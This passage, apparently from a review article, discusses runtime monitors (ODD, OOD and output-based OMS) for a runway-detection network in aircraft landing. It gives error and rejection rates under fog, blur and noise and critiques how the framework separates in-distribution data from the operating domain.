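In another test, Dario and colleagues altered the 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. This test did not involve the ODD monitor because the alterations did not change the aircraft's recorded position. The table shows some of the results as shares of all images.

| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | OOD monitor: errors let through | OOD monitor: correct outputs rejected | OMS monitor: errors let through | OMS monitor: correct outputs rejected |
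|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Mild noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Severe noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

Under severe noise, the network was wrong on more than four in five images. The OOD monitor stopped every error by rejecting every image, which was sensible because the network was nearly useless. Under mild noise, the monitor again stopped every error, but it also rejected almost all of the 68.1% of images that the network got right. Its four measurements showed that the images were abnormal, but not how much the noise had reduced the network's accuracy.

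With medium frosted blur, the network made nearly twice as many errors as on ordinary images, but the OOD monitor still rejected 19% of the images. The blur evidently left the four properties within their usual ranges. Adding the OMS monitor only reduced the errors let through from 32.7% to 27.5%.

The OMS monitor also did badly under severe noise, where it rejected 46% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the errors. A likely reason is that it examines the internal values for each box the network draws. If noise makes the network miss the runway and draw no box, the monitor has nothing to examine. Dario and colleagues conclude that a check of the picture should come first, so that the OMS monitor handles only pictures that look normal.

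They consider the OOD monitor's high rejection rate acceptable because such alterations are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a broken camera, but fog usually lasts for a whole approach. The crew would therefore lose the system for the entire landing, although the network is right on about 70% of images even in heavy fog.

### Whether the regions are really nested

Dario and colleagues assign each type of monitor a different kind of threat. ODD monitors check for violations of the operating conditions, OOD monitors for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD, and OMS monitors mainly for errors on familiar inputs. To keep these categories separate, the researchers place the in-distribution (ID) set inside the ODD. They acknowledge that the two are unrelated in theory, but justify the choice by noting that engineers generally collect training data to represent the ODD.

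In their own experiment, the training images matched this description only after the team had removed 36% of them. Removing such images is not always desirable. Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's ODD to be larger than the system's, to make the model more robust. For example, an engineer might train on approaches at 5° to the side so that the network works reliably at 4°. Those inputs would be ID but outside the system's ODD, and the framework has no separate category for this combination.

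Another difficulty is that an engineer can't assign threats to monitors from the diagram without knowing what the aircraft can measure. The written ODD excludes fog, so a foggy picture is an ODD violation by the framework's definitions. But the fog test relied on the OOD monitor, because the runway collection has no weather records for an ODD monitor to check. If the aircraft had a visibility sensor, the ODD monitor would handle the same picture.

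The experiment also leaves much of the OOD category untested. It included no new classes of object, which would be unlikely to show up in four simple image properties. It left out the real landing footage because the network had trained only on synthetic images, so the results don't show how often the monitors would reject pictures from a real camera.

The framework applies the same three measures to every monitor, so engineers can directly compare an ODD check, a brightness limit and a test of internal values, which normally come from different fields with different benchmarks. The OMS monitor stopped about as many errors on ordinary images as either of the others and rejected less than half as many correct outputs, but it still rejected about one correct output in twelve. Dario and colleagues judge that all of their monitors leave too little availability for deployment in safety-critical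 systems.
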